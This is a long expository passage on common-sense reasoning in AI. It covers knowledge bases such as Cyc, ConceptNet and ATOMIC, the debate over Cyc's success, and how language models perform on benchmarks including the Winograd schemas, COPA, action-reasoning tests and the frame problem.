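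Open Mind Common Sense took the opposite approach. From 2000, this project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) invited the public to type everyday facts into a website in plain English, such as "A knife is used for cutting". Its researchers then wrote patterns like "__ is used for __" to turn the sentences into triples, each with two concepts and a relation between them. The resulting network is called ConceptNet:

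```
knife — UsedFor — cutting
```

A program can follow such links to find other things that people use for cutting, and suggest scissors when there is no knife. It can also measure how closely two concepts are related. But the triple does not specify whether it is about all knives or most of them, or what they can cut. By 2017 ConceptNet had about 21 million links, many of them from dictionaries and other existing sources. Cyc's total that year was similar, so such totals are a poor measure of how knowledge bases differ.

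Chaudhri and colleagues consider triples too awkward or weak for general-purpose knowledge. In biomedicine, for instance, a drug may increase a gene's activity in one context and reduce it in another. Cycorp gives the example "Casey believes that Lara performed the patient examination". A triple can link Lara to the examination, but what Casey believes is a whole statement. Cyc's builders had given up frames in the 1980s for much the same reason.

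In a 2015 survey of common-sense reasoning, Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, pointed out that volunteers also leave out distinctions that reasoning depends on. In ConceptNet, a cake is located in an oven, and a cake is something that people eat. Both links are reasonable, but they are not true of the same cake at the same time, and neither link includes a time. Davis and Marcus thought crowds could supply many facts cheaply but would not work out a systematic theory of time or space. Experts can work out such a theory, but they are slow and there are few of them.

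ATOMIC, which Maarten Sap and others published in 2019, is about events instead of things. Its authors paid people online to complete sentences about what happens before and after an everyday event, and sorted the 877,000 answers into nine kinds of if-then link. The nearest it comes to the fact about knives is an entry of this kind:

```
PersonX cuts the bread
    → before this, PersonX needed to get a knife
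    → after this, PersonX wants to make a sandwich
```

This supports guesses about what somebody probably did, wanted or felt, which SUMO and ConceptNet handle less well. It also takes fewer steps. Cyc needed six rules to work out that a mother smiles when she sees her daughter's first step, where a single ATOMIC-style link from "PersonX sees her baby walk" to "PersonX feels happy" would be enough. But the link does not include the reason for the happiness. In Cyc's proof, the happiness depends on the girl not having walked before, so the same rules would not predict a smile at her thousandth step, while a program with only the link would predict one every time.

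### The case for explicit knowledge

Marcus later joined Lenat to defend Cyc's approach in a paper they finished on 31 July 2023, a month before Lenat died. They list 16 abilities that an AI system should have before people trust it with high-stakes decisions, including explaining its answers, revising them when new information arrives, and keeping track of which statements hold in which context. They argue that language models were weak in most of these, and that Cyc had at least a working solution for each.

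Lenat and Marcus's strongest argument is that Cyc can explain an answer by listing every statement behind it and where each one came from. In a project with the Cleveland Clinic, researchers had found statistical links between patients' genetic mutations and their diseases, but many of the links were spurious. For each link, Cyc searched for a chain of causes that could explain it. One chain of about ten steps ran from a mutation, through a protein and the reaction it assists, to early osteoporosis. The chain also implied that the patient should have slightly raised levels of vitamin D, which the researchers could check in the hospital's records. This made it much more useful than an explanation that only sounds plausible. Lenat and Marcus do not report how many of the chains passed such checks.

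Lenat and Marcus's other main claim is that Cyc reasons quickly in a language about as expressive as English. Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, thought that Lenat had at first seen the search for correct inferences as the main problem. Cyc's solution was a collection of special-purpose reasoners, each of which estimates how long it will need. The program does not call those with estimates that are too long, and it interrupts any that overrun. Lenat and Marcus write that Cyc often produces arguments a hundred steps long within seconds.

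Cyc misses some conclusions. No procedure can find everything that follows from a set of statements in higher-order logic, which CycL uses, so a designer who wants such an expressive language cannot also have complete inference. Lenat wrote in 1995 that the team had given up completeness "in return for expressiveness and efficiency". That is a sensible choice, since people miss conclusions too, but judging it requires knowing how many useful conclusions Cyc misses, and the 2023 paper contains no test scores or measured times. The best public timings come from the Project Halo chemistry exam two decades earlier, on which the repaired system ran for 27 hours. Cyc may have become far faster since then, but nobody outside the company can confirm it.

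Lenat and Marcus conceded that Cyc's English was often not good enough, and hoped that language models could help. They asked GPT-3 to translate into CycL a question about whether the listener had touched something blue in Paris on a particular day. The result looked nearly right, but it had the date touching the object and left out the listener. They suggested that repairing such drafts might be easier for Cyc than translating the English from scratch. In return, Cyc could check a model's answers. It could also generate training data for the model, in the form of billions of truths so obvious that hardly anyone writes them down, such as that people believe cats can breathe.

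### Did Cyc fail?

In 2015, Pedro Domingos, a machine-learning researcher, called Cyc "the most notorious failure in the history of AI". Davis found the wording harsh and noted that Domingos had little use for any knowledge-based method. But Davis also wrote that many people who worked on knowledge representation more or less agreed.

Davis thought that nobody outside Cycorp knew enough to give a verdict. Cyc has no single task to be judged on, unlike a translation program. Checking its statements would not help much, because people wrote them by hand and nearly all of them are probably true. How much common sense Cyc lacks matters more, but nobody has a complete list to compare it with. The few published examples of its reasoning mostly combined classification with simple restrictions on what kinds of thing can go together. But customers had been paying for 30 years, so they must have been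 reasonably satisfied.

Davis proposed that outsiders test Cyc on a varied collection of everyday inferences. For each failure, they would record whether Cyc lacked the knowledge or its inference engine could not use it. If the engine was at fault, they would record whether its methods were too weak, it ran out of time or it selected a wrong answer over the right one. They would also measure how much work it took to add missing knowledge. This would have been more informative than a single score, but it would have needed Cycorp's help. No such study has appeared. Jarrold's *Validation of Intelligence in Large Rule-Based Systems with Common Sense* described four kinds of test that he was developing at Cycorp in 2001, including challenge problems and checks on the integrity of the knowledge base.

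Liu concluded more firmly that the project had failed. He measured it against Lenat's own goal, a program that would learn by reading and then make discoveries through experiments. By that standard he is right. Nine years after Lenat called Cyc done, people still checked each axiom by hand before adding it. In a 2006 experiment, Cyc and a statistical parser together turned English sentences into CycL, and reviewers judged only about half of the results correct. There is also no public sign of Cyc doing experiments.

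Cyc came last of three in Project Halo's chemistry exam, so Liu's claim that it never performed on public benchmarks needs a qualification. But Cyc has no published results on the standard tests that other AI researchers use. In 2025 Liu wrote to Cycorp to ask about such results, the size of the knowledge base, who led the company and whether it would release more of Cyc, but he got no reply.

He also argues that Cyc's known commercial uses are ordinary expert systems and database searches, which larger companies sell too, and that nothing shows its common sense gave it an advantage. The evidence for this is thinner, because most of the contracts are secret and the Cleveland system did reuse much of Cyc's general knowledge, though nobody compared it with a system without that knowledge. Former employees have written online that programmers often wrote special code to produce answers that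 Lenat believed Cyc had worked out from general principles. Liu treats these reports as unverified rumours.

The best argument in the essay concerns the reason for building Cyc. In 1995 Lenat held that a program needs a great deal of common sense before it can understand English, so people had to enter that knowledge by hand. In 2023 he hoped that language models, which nobody had given any axioms, would translate English into CycL. If translation requires common sense, the models must have picked some up from text alone, which Lenat had thought impossible. If it doesn't, Cyc did not need millions of axioms before it could start to read. Lenat could have answered that the models' translations were full of mistakes and that Cyc would have to correct them. That would leave Cyc a role, but a much smaller one than he had planned.

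### A proposal for an open successor

In 1995 Lenat asked how far people would get with something simpler than Cyc that lacked common sense, and predicted that experience would answer the question. One of his examples was a spelling checker that could tell that Huck was resting his bare toes on a wooden dock, not a wooden "sock". Chaudhri and colleagues quote his question and note that researchers have since made great progress on many of the tasks he had in mind, including spelling correction, translation and searching several databases at once. They credit this progress, none of which depended on Cyc, to neural networks, automated agents and knowledge graphs, which are large networks of facts about particular people, places and things.

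They still think that AI lacks a trustworthy store of general knowledge. Robot builders, for instance, write the everyday knowledge that their machines need from scratch for each project. After their 2025 workshop, they proposed a new resource that would differ from Cyc in several ways:

- It would be open-source, with a licence that lets anyone reuse it, and a non-profit foundation would run it.
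- Many groups would contribute separate modules for particular tasks, and a programmer could install one with a single command.
- Each formal statement would come with its source and the context in which it holds.
- Language models would draft formal statements, and people would check them.

Their example is Hugging Face, a website for sharing machine-learning models. They argue that it succeeded because it concentrated on specific tasks and made different models work together. Ontologies such as SUMO are already available, but they are not designed for any particular task.

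This seems to explain the past better than secrecy alone. OpenCyc was free for 15 years and few people built on it, though it contained mostly classifications and hardly any of the general rules that made Cyc distinctive. No one has yet offered a large collection of such rules in a form that outsiders find easy to use, so the proposal has not been fairly tested.

Making the modules work together will probably be the hardest part. Programs can't easily convert knowledge from one formal language to another the way they convert pictures between file formats. Even within one language, authors make different choices, as two groups in DARPA's project found when they merged their knowledge bases. An ordinary verb can also express different relations, as in "the bottle contains wine" and "the wine contains alcohol", and two modules that treated these relations as one would draw false conclusions.

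Chaudhri and colleagues also acknowledge that earlier successes in formalising basic subjects such as time, space and causes owed much to a few unusually gifted people, including Hayes, Hobbs and Davis. They hope a repeatable method can replace such talent, with researchers collecting a subject's concepts from sample texts, writing rough axioms for all of them, then refining the axioms in stages. The workshop agreed overwhelmingly that AI needs such a resource, but most of the paper's authors work on knowledge representation or related subjects, and some had worked on Cyc. They have to persuade engineers who have managed without such a resource.

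## 2018 to 2026: language models take the same tests

Lenat had people write Cyc's axioms because he thought a program needed common sense before it could learn from text. Language models started without common sense or hand-written axioms. A language model is a neural network that developers train to predict words in an enormous body of text by adjusting millions or billions of numbers, called parameters. Between 2018 and 2020, these models went from scoring slightly better than guessing to scoring nearly as well as humans on a test that logicians had designed to require common-sense knowledge.

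### The Winograd Schema Challenge

Lenat's sentence about the police and the demonstrators is a variant of one in Terry Winograd's doctoral thesis of 1972. In 2010 Hector Levesque proposed a test made of such sentences. The standard example comes from *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, by Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern: "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big." Here "it" means the trophy, but if "small" replaces "big", "it" means the suitcase. A program therefore can't get both versions right by always choosing the nearer noun.

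The designers also left out pairs that a program could solve with simple word associations. In "The women stopped taking the pills because they were pregnant", a program can tell who "they" are without understanding the rest of the sentence, since pills are never pregnant. Levesque and his colleagues called a good schema "Google-proof", meaning that access to a large body of text would probably not help much.

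A logician might approach the trophy with two axioms, which Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022), in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, give in words:

```
¬Fits(o, c) ∧ Smaller(c2, c) → ¬Fits(o, c2)
¬Fits(o, c) ∧ Larger(o2, o)  → ¬Fits(o2, c)
```

One axiom states that if an object doesn't fit in a container, it won't fit in a smaller container. Another states that a larger object won't fit in the original container either. In the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", "too big" implies that a smaller one would solve the problem. By the first axiom, a smaller suitcase wouldn't hold the trophy, so "it" must be the trophy. A robot could use the same axioms to pack a suitcase.

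The challenge ran as a competition only once, in 2016. Six programs tried 60 similar pronoun problems taken from existing texts. The best, a neural network, got 58 per cent right, which was too low for a prize according to NYU's *The Winograd Schema Challenge*. Most of the others used only the hand-written knowledge that the published examples required, and they did no better than chance on new ones. Ontoprise's chemistry system had also done much better on its sample questions than on the exam.

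In 2019, Arpit Sharma tested his reasoning program on 285 schema sentences. It solved 84 per cent of them when people prepared the sentences and supplied the background knowledge by hand, but fewer than half when a parser prepared the sentences. The deduction worked, but the program often could not translate the English into the formulas it needed.

Language models skip that step. One way to use them is to put each candidate in place of the pronoun and see which sentence the model rates as more probable. Researchers then raised the scores with larger models and with extra training on pronoun problems. These are some of the results that Kocijan and colleagues list for the standard set of 273 sentences:

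| Date | Method | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Rules applied to the results of web searches | 57% |
| 2018 | An early type of neural language model | 64% |
| May 2019 | BERT, with extra training on pronouns | 73% |
| November 2019 | RoBERTa, with extra training on WinoGrande | 90% |
| 2020 | GPT-3, with no extra training | 88% |

In a 2015 test, people got 92 per cent of the original Winograd schemas right. Paid online workers later wrote about 44,000 similar problems for a set called WinoGrande.

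The challenge's designers Davis and Morgenstern, writing with Kocijan and others, gave several reasons for not concluding that the models had common sense. Simple word associations are enough to solve 37 of the 273 sentences. Models that chose the right noun often could not pick the correct explanation for the choice. Yanai Elazar and colleagues had found that scores dropped considerably under stricter marking and with different training. Kocijan and colleagues thought the basic mistake was to assume that a machine must use the same knowledge as people to solve a problem.

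GPT-3's result is harder to dismiss, because nobody trained it on pronoun problems. It may have seen some of the schemas, which had been on the web since 2011, but a model that had only memorised them probably would not do well on new ones. Whatever name one gives this ability, Levesque and his colleagues were wrong in 2012 to call it "wildly implausible" that statistical properties of words could resolve the pronoun in the sentence about the demonstrators.

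### Questions about causes

COPA, the Choice of Plausible Alternatives, tests knowledge of causes more directly. Melissa Roemmele and colleagues published it in 2011 with 1,000 questions, half of them for development and half for testing. *An Information-theoretic Approach to Prompt Engineering Without Ground Truth Labels* (2022) includes these examples:

- The man broke his toe. What was the cause? He got a hole in his sock, or he dropped a hammer on his foot.
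- I tipped the bottle. What happened as a result? The liquid in it froze, or the liquid poured out.

*From Test-Taking to Test-Making* (2024) explains that the wrong alternative should be related to the first sentence, but not causally. Socks are related to toes, so a program that only looks for related words should do badly. Google's T5 model nevertheless scored about 95 per cent in 2019.

Some of this success came from flaws in the questions. *When Choosing Plausible Alternatives, Clever Hans can be Clever* (2019) showed that certain words were more common in the right alternatives than in the wrong ones, so a model could do better than chance without the first sentence. The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from people. Han and Wang (2021), in *Doing Good or Doing Right?*, found that models also favoured the alternative closer in meaning to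 the first sentence. They tested models on a harder set in which causes and effects are more difficult to tell apart. If the choice for the tipped bottle were between "the liquid poured out" and "my elbow hit it", both would be causally linked to the tipping, so the right answer would depend only on whether the question was about the cause or the effect.

Even without such flaws, COPA mostly tests recall, because people have written about dropped hammers and broken toes many times. To find out whether a model can work out causes it has never read about, researchers need questions that no text answers. Zhijing Jin and colleagues published two sets of such questions in 2023.

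Corr2Cause uses letters in place of real things. Suppose that A, B and C are the only variables, that A and B are independent of each other, and that each correlates with C. Does A cause C? A and B would normally correlate if C caused them both, or if the causes formed a chain, such as A causing C and C causing B. That leaves only the structure in which A and B each cause C, so the answer is yes. Jin and colleagues tested 17 language models, and most did little better than chance. Extra training greatly improved the scores, but they fell again when the researchers reworded the questions or renamed the variables.

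CLadder is a test based on Pearl's structural causal models. Each question describes a causal structure, gives some probabilities, and asks about an observation, an intervention or what would have happened otherwise. Some of the stories agree with common sense, some contradict it, and some use invented words. GPT-4 got about 62 per cent right in 2023, and about 70 per cent when prompted to work through a formal causal analysis. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so its scores are a poor guide to what current models can do, but any test still needs to distinguish recalling a cause from inferring one.

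Alaswad, Alrahhal and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Need World Models for AGI*, argue that the weakness comes from the training itself. They write that predicting text captures which things tend to occur together, whereas reasoning about an intervention requires knowing what would follow from an action. Pearl had made a similar point about data on smoking and cancer. But text also contains people's reports of what happened when they dried the grass or gave up smoking, and their explanations of why. A model can learn many causal facts from these, as its COPA score suggests, without being able to derive new ones from numbers.

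### Tests of action and change

From 2023, several groups tested how language models reason about actions, the subject of the frame problem, in the kind of small domain that logicians had used for decades. TRAC, by Weinan He and colleagues (2023), is set in the blocks world, with at most five blocks and a few actions. Its questions include what would be true after some actions, whether an action is possible, and whether a plan reaches its goal.

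Kokel, Katz and colleagues (2024), in *ACPBench*, used 13 domains, among them a ferry that carries cars and a group of people who swap possessions. Twelve of the domains already existed in PDDL, a planning language that descends from STRIPS. Kokel and colleagues wrote the swapping domain themselves and used templates to turn all 13 into English. One of their seven tasks, progression, is to work out what an action changes. The correct answers come from a rule that Fikes and Nilsson would have recognised:

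```
new state = (old state − delete list) ∪ add list
```

Kokel and colleagues drew their questions from four kinds of fact, two of which are about things that do not change. When somebody moves the blue object A from the house to the garden, "A is in the house" becomes false and "A is in the garden" becomes true, while "A is blue" stays true and "A is green" stays false.

In 2024 GPT-4o answered 90 per cent of the multiple-choice progression questions correctly, and OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview answered 96 per cent. When they had to check a whole plan, they scored only 54 and 63 per cent. Extra training on eight of the domains raised a small model's score on yes-or-no questions in the other five from 45 to 81 per cent, so at least some of what it learned applied beyond the domains it was trained on.

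*ActionReasoningBench* (Handa, Dolin and colleagues, 2024) used longer stories, of up to 19 actions, in eight domains. Many of its questions required the model to list every property of an object or of the whole state. An answer set solver, which uses a descendant of Reiter's default logic, worked out the correct answers.

Models tracked direct effects about equally well however many actions there were, but their accuracy on properties that no action can change, such as which rooms connect, fell as the stories grew longer. These properties are the easiest ones for a logic program with the law of inertia to track. Handa and colleagues suggest that the models overlooked these properties because no action mentioned them.

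Handa and colleagues also added rules for indirect effects. In their blocks world, a block is clear if nothing is on top of it, and stable if it is clear and on the table. Lifting one block off another can make the lower one clear, and also stable if it is on the table, although the description of lifting mentions neither effect. On questions that required a full list of properties under these rules, GPT-4o got none right and o1-preview got 18.4 per cent right.

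Those two figures make the models look worse than they are, because a list with one property missing counted as wrong. The published percentages and error margins imply that o1-preview answered 7 of 38 questions correctly. On yes-or-no questions with the same rules, GPT-4o's score fell from 81 per cent after one action to 57 per cent after 19, and o1-preview's fell from 86 to 71 per cent. GPT-4o often failed to mention the new properties. Handa and colleagues suspected that it remembered the published versions of these domains, which lacked those properties.

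### ProRAC: rewriting the state after every action

A model that answers in one go has to follow many changes at once. Wu and Liu (2025), in *ProRAC*, which appeared in November 2025, divided the work into separate requests to the model:

1. Extract the initial state, the list of actions and the question from the text.
2. For each action in turn, check that it is possible, then write out the new state of every object.
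3. Compare the final state with the question.

In one of their examples, a truck drives from depot 1 to depot 0. The model copies the states of the crates, pallets and hoists unchanged and updates only the truck's location. One part of the question is whether it is true that crate 0 is *not* clear. The final state lists crate 0 as clear, so the answer is no.

With this method, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 all scored 100 per cent on the parts of TRAC that Wu and Liu used. On ActionReasoningBench it usually helped the two larger models, but not always:

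| Domain and task | Model | Asked directly | With ProRAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depots, list the whole state | GPT-4o | 74% | 95% |
| Mystery, effects of an action | DeepSeek-V3 | 52% | 100% |
| Visitall, list the whole state | GPT-4o | 80% | 53% |
| Depots, effects of an action | GPT-4o mini | 58% | 44% |

In Visitall a robot moves around a grid, and the starting description lists every connection between locations. Wu and Liu think this long list made it harder for the model to copy the state accurately. The table is only rough evidence, since some rows are based on about 15 questions. Wu and Liu also found wrong answers in ActionReasoningBench's answer key. They corrected the ones they noticed but could not check every answer, so the earlier scores on that test may be somewhat too low.

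ProRAC faces what Thielscher called the inferential frame problem. For a story with 28 objects and 19 actions, the largest numbers in ActionReasoningBench, the model would have to write 532 object descriptions, most of them unchanged. It could make a mistake in any copy, and a mistake in one state carries over into the next.

Wu and Liu sorted the errors they saw under three familiar names:

- **Frame problem:** after an action, the model changed an object that had nothing to do with it, or failed to change one that did.
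- **Ramification problem:** the model moved a block to the table but did not notice that the block underneath was now clear.
- **Qualification problem:** the model overlooked that an action's conditions were met, or invented an extra condition and declared the action impossible.

The second category fits well, but the others fit less well. Failing to update an object that an action directly affects is a mistake about an effect, whereas the frame problem concerns what an action leaves unchanged. The qualification problem arises because nobody can list every condition for an action, but in these tests the prompt supplies the complete list and the model departs from it. Inventing conditions may even reflect everyday reasoning, since a person told that a truck can drive away if it is at the depot will still assume that it needs fuel. Wu and Liu don't report how many errors fell into each category,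 so their study cannot show which of the three problems is most common in models.

### Keeping track in 2026

Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *WMIP*, later tested 18 models, including stronger ones such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on a simpler kind of tracking. In one item, Leo, James and Carol start with 15, 18 and 15 points. Carol gives Leo 2 points, then Leo loses 2, then he loses 3. The correct answer for Leo's final score is 12.

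The models scored much higher when they could write down their steps. When they had to reply with only a number, they correctly answered 31.7 per cent of the items with three, five or seven changes, although they got 84.9 per cent of single sums right. When the prompt told them to think step by step, the score on the same items rose to 88 per cent, and 12 of the 18 models made no mistakes. GPT-5.2 had the highest score without written steps, 56 out of 60, and got all 60 right with them. With 50 or more changes and no written steps, no model got more than 10 per cent right.

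Part of the low score comes from models following the required format. Claude Opus 4.5 got only 14 of the 60 items right without writing out steps, but all 60 with them, and some models repeatedly hit the limit on answer length. Other errors were real. In some items, none of the changes involved the person in the question, so the answer was the starting number. Nine small models gave 95 properly formatted answers to questions of this kind about one person, and 86 were wrong. These are almost pure failures of inertia, since the models only had to repeat a number from the prompt.

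Alaswad and colleagues compared language models with programs that have an explicit state. They invented a game, wrote its rules in English and converted the rules into a simulator. Programs that learned by playing in the simulator won about 79 per cent of their games, against 11 per cent for language models that worked from text. The language models sometimes made illegal moves or lost track of the position. But the other programs had practised the game, so the gap could come from practice as well as from the explicit state.

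### Translating into logic

A language model can translate a problem into a formal language and leave the reasoning to a solver. Lenat and Marcus proposed this approach for Cyc in 2023, when other researchers were already building such systems. Yang, Shao and colleagues (2025) describe several in *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence*. In LLM+P, the model writes a planning problem in PDDL, and a conventional planner solves it. In Logic-LM and LINC, the model writes logical formulas, and a logic solver derives the conclusions. The solver doesn't drop a fact after 19 actions, but it can use only what the model has written.

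Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, measured one part of this job. They collected 90 goals in plain English, many from people who had never used PDDL, for domains that included several video games. A request for player p1 to build a pulse tank and have at least 1,000 resources, for example, should come out like this:

```
(:goal (and
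  (made p1 pulse_tank_type)
  (<= 1000 (resources p1))))
```

Half of the goals could not be expressed in the domain's vocabulary, and the model was supposed to flag these. Six models from 2025 got between 92 and 96 per cent right. Only one of their 540 answers had invalid syntax. The most common mistake, made 18 times, was to produce a formal goal for a request that the domain could not express. This mistake is the most dangerous kind because a planner will find a valid plan for the wrong goal. SRI's engineers had made a similar mistake by hand when they left "in wartime" out of their formula about ballistic missiles.

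These models received a finished description of the domain. Writing one is harder, because every precondition and effect has to be right. In LLM+AL, which Adam Ishay and Joohyung Lee published in 2025, the model translates the actions as well. It writes in an action language that is related to Lifschitz's C and supports the law of inertia, and a solver works out the consequences. According to Wu and Liu, the method works on planning problems but needs human help, because the model consistently mistranslates some of them.

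A third kind of system uses goal-directed logic programs, which work backwards from a question to the facts that support an answer. Tudor, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning*, present one called s(CASP) as a simpler, open alternative to Cyc. It supports defaults with exceptions, and it can translate its proof into English as an explanation. They describe a chatbot that uses the following rule, in slightly simplified notation, to choose what to talk about next (":-" means "if"):

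```
next_topic(A, B) :-
    film(A), film(B), person(C),
    acted_in(C, A), acted_in(C, B).
```

If a user mentions *Titanic*, the language model translates the remark into a statement that the current topic is the film *Titanic*. The solver then looks for a film B and a person C that satisfy all five conditions. Leonardo DiCaprio acted in both *Titanic* and *Catch Me If You Can*, so the second film is a suitable topic. The language model turns this result into a remark about that film.

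The conversation can go wrong at several points. If the user meant the ship, the translation is wrong, and the solver will reason correctly about the wrong subject. If the knowledge base doesn't include DiCaprio's part in the second film, the solver will miss the connection. The rule also doesn't require A and B to be different, so it proves that *Titanic* is a good topic to follow *Titanic*. None of these is an error of deduction, and a reader could at least use the system's explanation to find the faulty step.

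Tudor and colleagues also have the language model write some of the knowledge. One entry connects *Titanic* with a Batman film because in both a hero sacrifices himself for others. This saves the labour that made Cyc so expensive, but a proof that uses an entry written by the model is only as reliable as that entry. The 2025 proposal for an open successor to Cyc would have people check such entries.

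### Solved, avoided or never faced?

If a language model reads that somebody painted object A blue and then moved it to the garden, and answers that A is still blue, has it solved the frame problem?

The case for saying yes rests on behaviour. Nobody gives the models any frame axioms, and by 2024 the best ones were right about a single action more than nine times out of ten. Oka (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems*, extends the claim to the philosophers' version of the frame problem. Oka asked 13 models to act as a city guide and gave them ten facts about the city, such as that mimosas were in bloom and that a building might collapse at any moment. The models had to decide which facts mattered for a route to the library, then revise the route when a path closed. Several commercial models consistently scored highly.

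This test is much easier than Dennett's. The model has to pick the relevant facts from the ten listed in the prompt, whereas R1D1 had to find the bomb among everything it knew, without being told to look. The test also includes no map, so no particular route can be correct, and a sensible-sounding answer may earn high marks.

One could argue instead that models avoid the problem, much as STRIPS did. The words "painted A blue" stay in the model's input while it reads about the move, so to answer correctly it only has to find the last mention of A's colour. That strategy amounts to the law of inertia, and it works whenever the text reports every change. ProRAC makes the copying explicit. It is unclear whether models do anything like this internally, since, as Hou and colleagues point out, final answers cannot show whether a model keeps a running state or works it out again when asked. The errors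 on unchanged rooms and unchanged scores also suggest that models do not apply inertia as a general rule.

Others would say that a language model never faces the frame problem, because the problem was how to *state* the effects of actions in logic, and a language model has no axioms. This seems right about the logical problem, and it explains why the problem returns as soon as a model has to write input for a solver. But PDDL and the action languages already include a way of carrying facts forward, which researchers worked out between 1970 and the 1990s, so the model has to supply only the effects.

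This doesn't mean that models have escaped the wider problem of relevance. Dennett's ideal robot would ignore most of what it knew, whereas a standard language model compares each new word in its input with all the earlier ones, which is practical only because modern computers are so fast. The model doesn't store what it learned in training as a list of facts to search, which may be why it never gets stuck like R2D1. But the tests of action provide every relevant fact and rule, so they don't measure how well the model finds relevant information that nobody has selected for it. A fairer test based on Dennett's story would mention the bomb on the wagon once, many pages before the robot needs its battery, and then require only a plan.
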